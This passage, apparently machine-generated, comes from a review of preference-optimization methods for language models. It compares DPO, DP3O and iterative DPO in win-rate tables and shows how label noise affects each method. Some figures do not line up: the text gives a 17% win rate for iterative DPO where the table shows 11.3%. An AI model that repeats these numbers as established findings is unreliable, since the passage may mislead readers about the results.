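where the distillation loss matches DPO's implicit preferences to the explicit model's probabilities. With α = 0, this is preference distillation with a reference model in the policy's score. Soft labels reduce the noise in the training signal, since a preference of 80% enters the loss as 0.8 instead of as a random yes or no. In exchange, the policy inherits the reward model's errors. Every tested value of α below 1 beat plain DPO.

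The main comparison used the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each win rate below is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Method | Judge of new answers | Average win rate (%) | Training time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | None | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | None | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | Implicit reward | 66.8 | Not given |
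| Iterative DPO | Separate reward model | 72.7 | 2.67 |
| Iterative DP3O | Separate reward model | 74.3 | Not given |

Iterative DPO works much like the online DPO of Swamy and colleagues, with three rounds of new answers. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 3.5 points when an implicit reward judged those answers. Using a separate reward model as the judge instead added another 5.9 points. In this experiment, both the new answers and the quality of the judge contributed to the gap, but the quality of the judge contributed more.

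DP3O closes about half the gap without generating any new answers, and takes 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable in performance, although their scores differ by almost five points. In tests on UltraFeedback, DP3O beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 2.5 points with Mistral-7B and 1.1 with Llama-3-8B, but tied with it on MT-Bench.

These results suggest that separate reward models help mainly because they score new text more accurately. It is less certain why they do so, but the most direct evidence, from the paraphrase tests, is for the effect of wording. The generation–verification gap may explain why a second stage is still useful once an accurate reward model exists. No study has yet varied the difficulty of generation while holding response length, coverage and reward model accuracy fixed.

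The advantage also depends on label quality. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after randomly flipping some of the training labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO's answers beat those of the starting model only 17% of the time. This much noise turns a true preference of 90% into an observed one of 54%. A reward model that learns this correctly gives DP3O a label close to one half, which barely changes the policy. Iterative DPO instead generates eight answers, keeps the ones with the highest and lowest scores, and trains as if the higher-scoring one were certainly better. When the scores are mostly noise, this procedure selects the reward model's largest errors and trains the policy on them.
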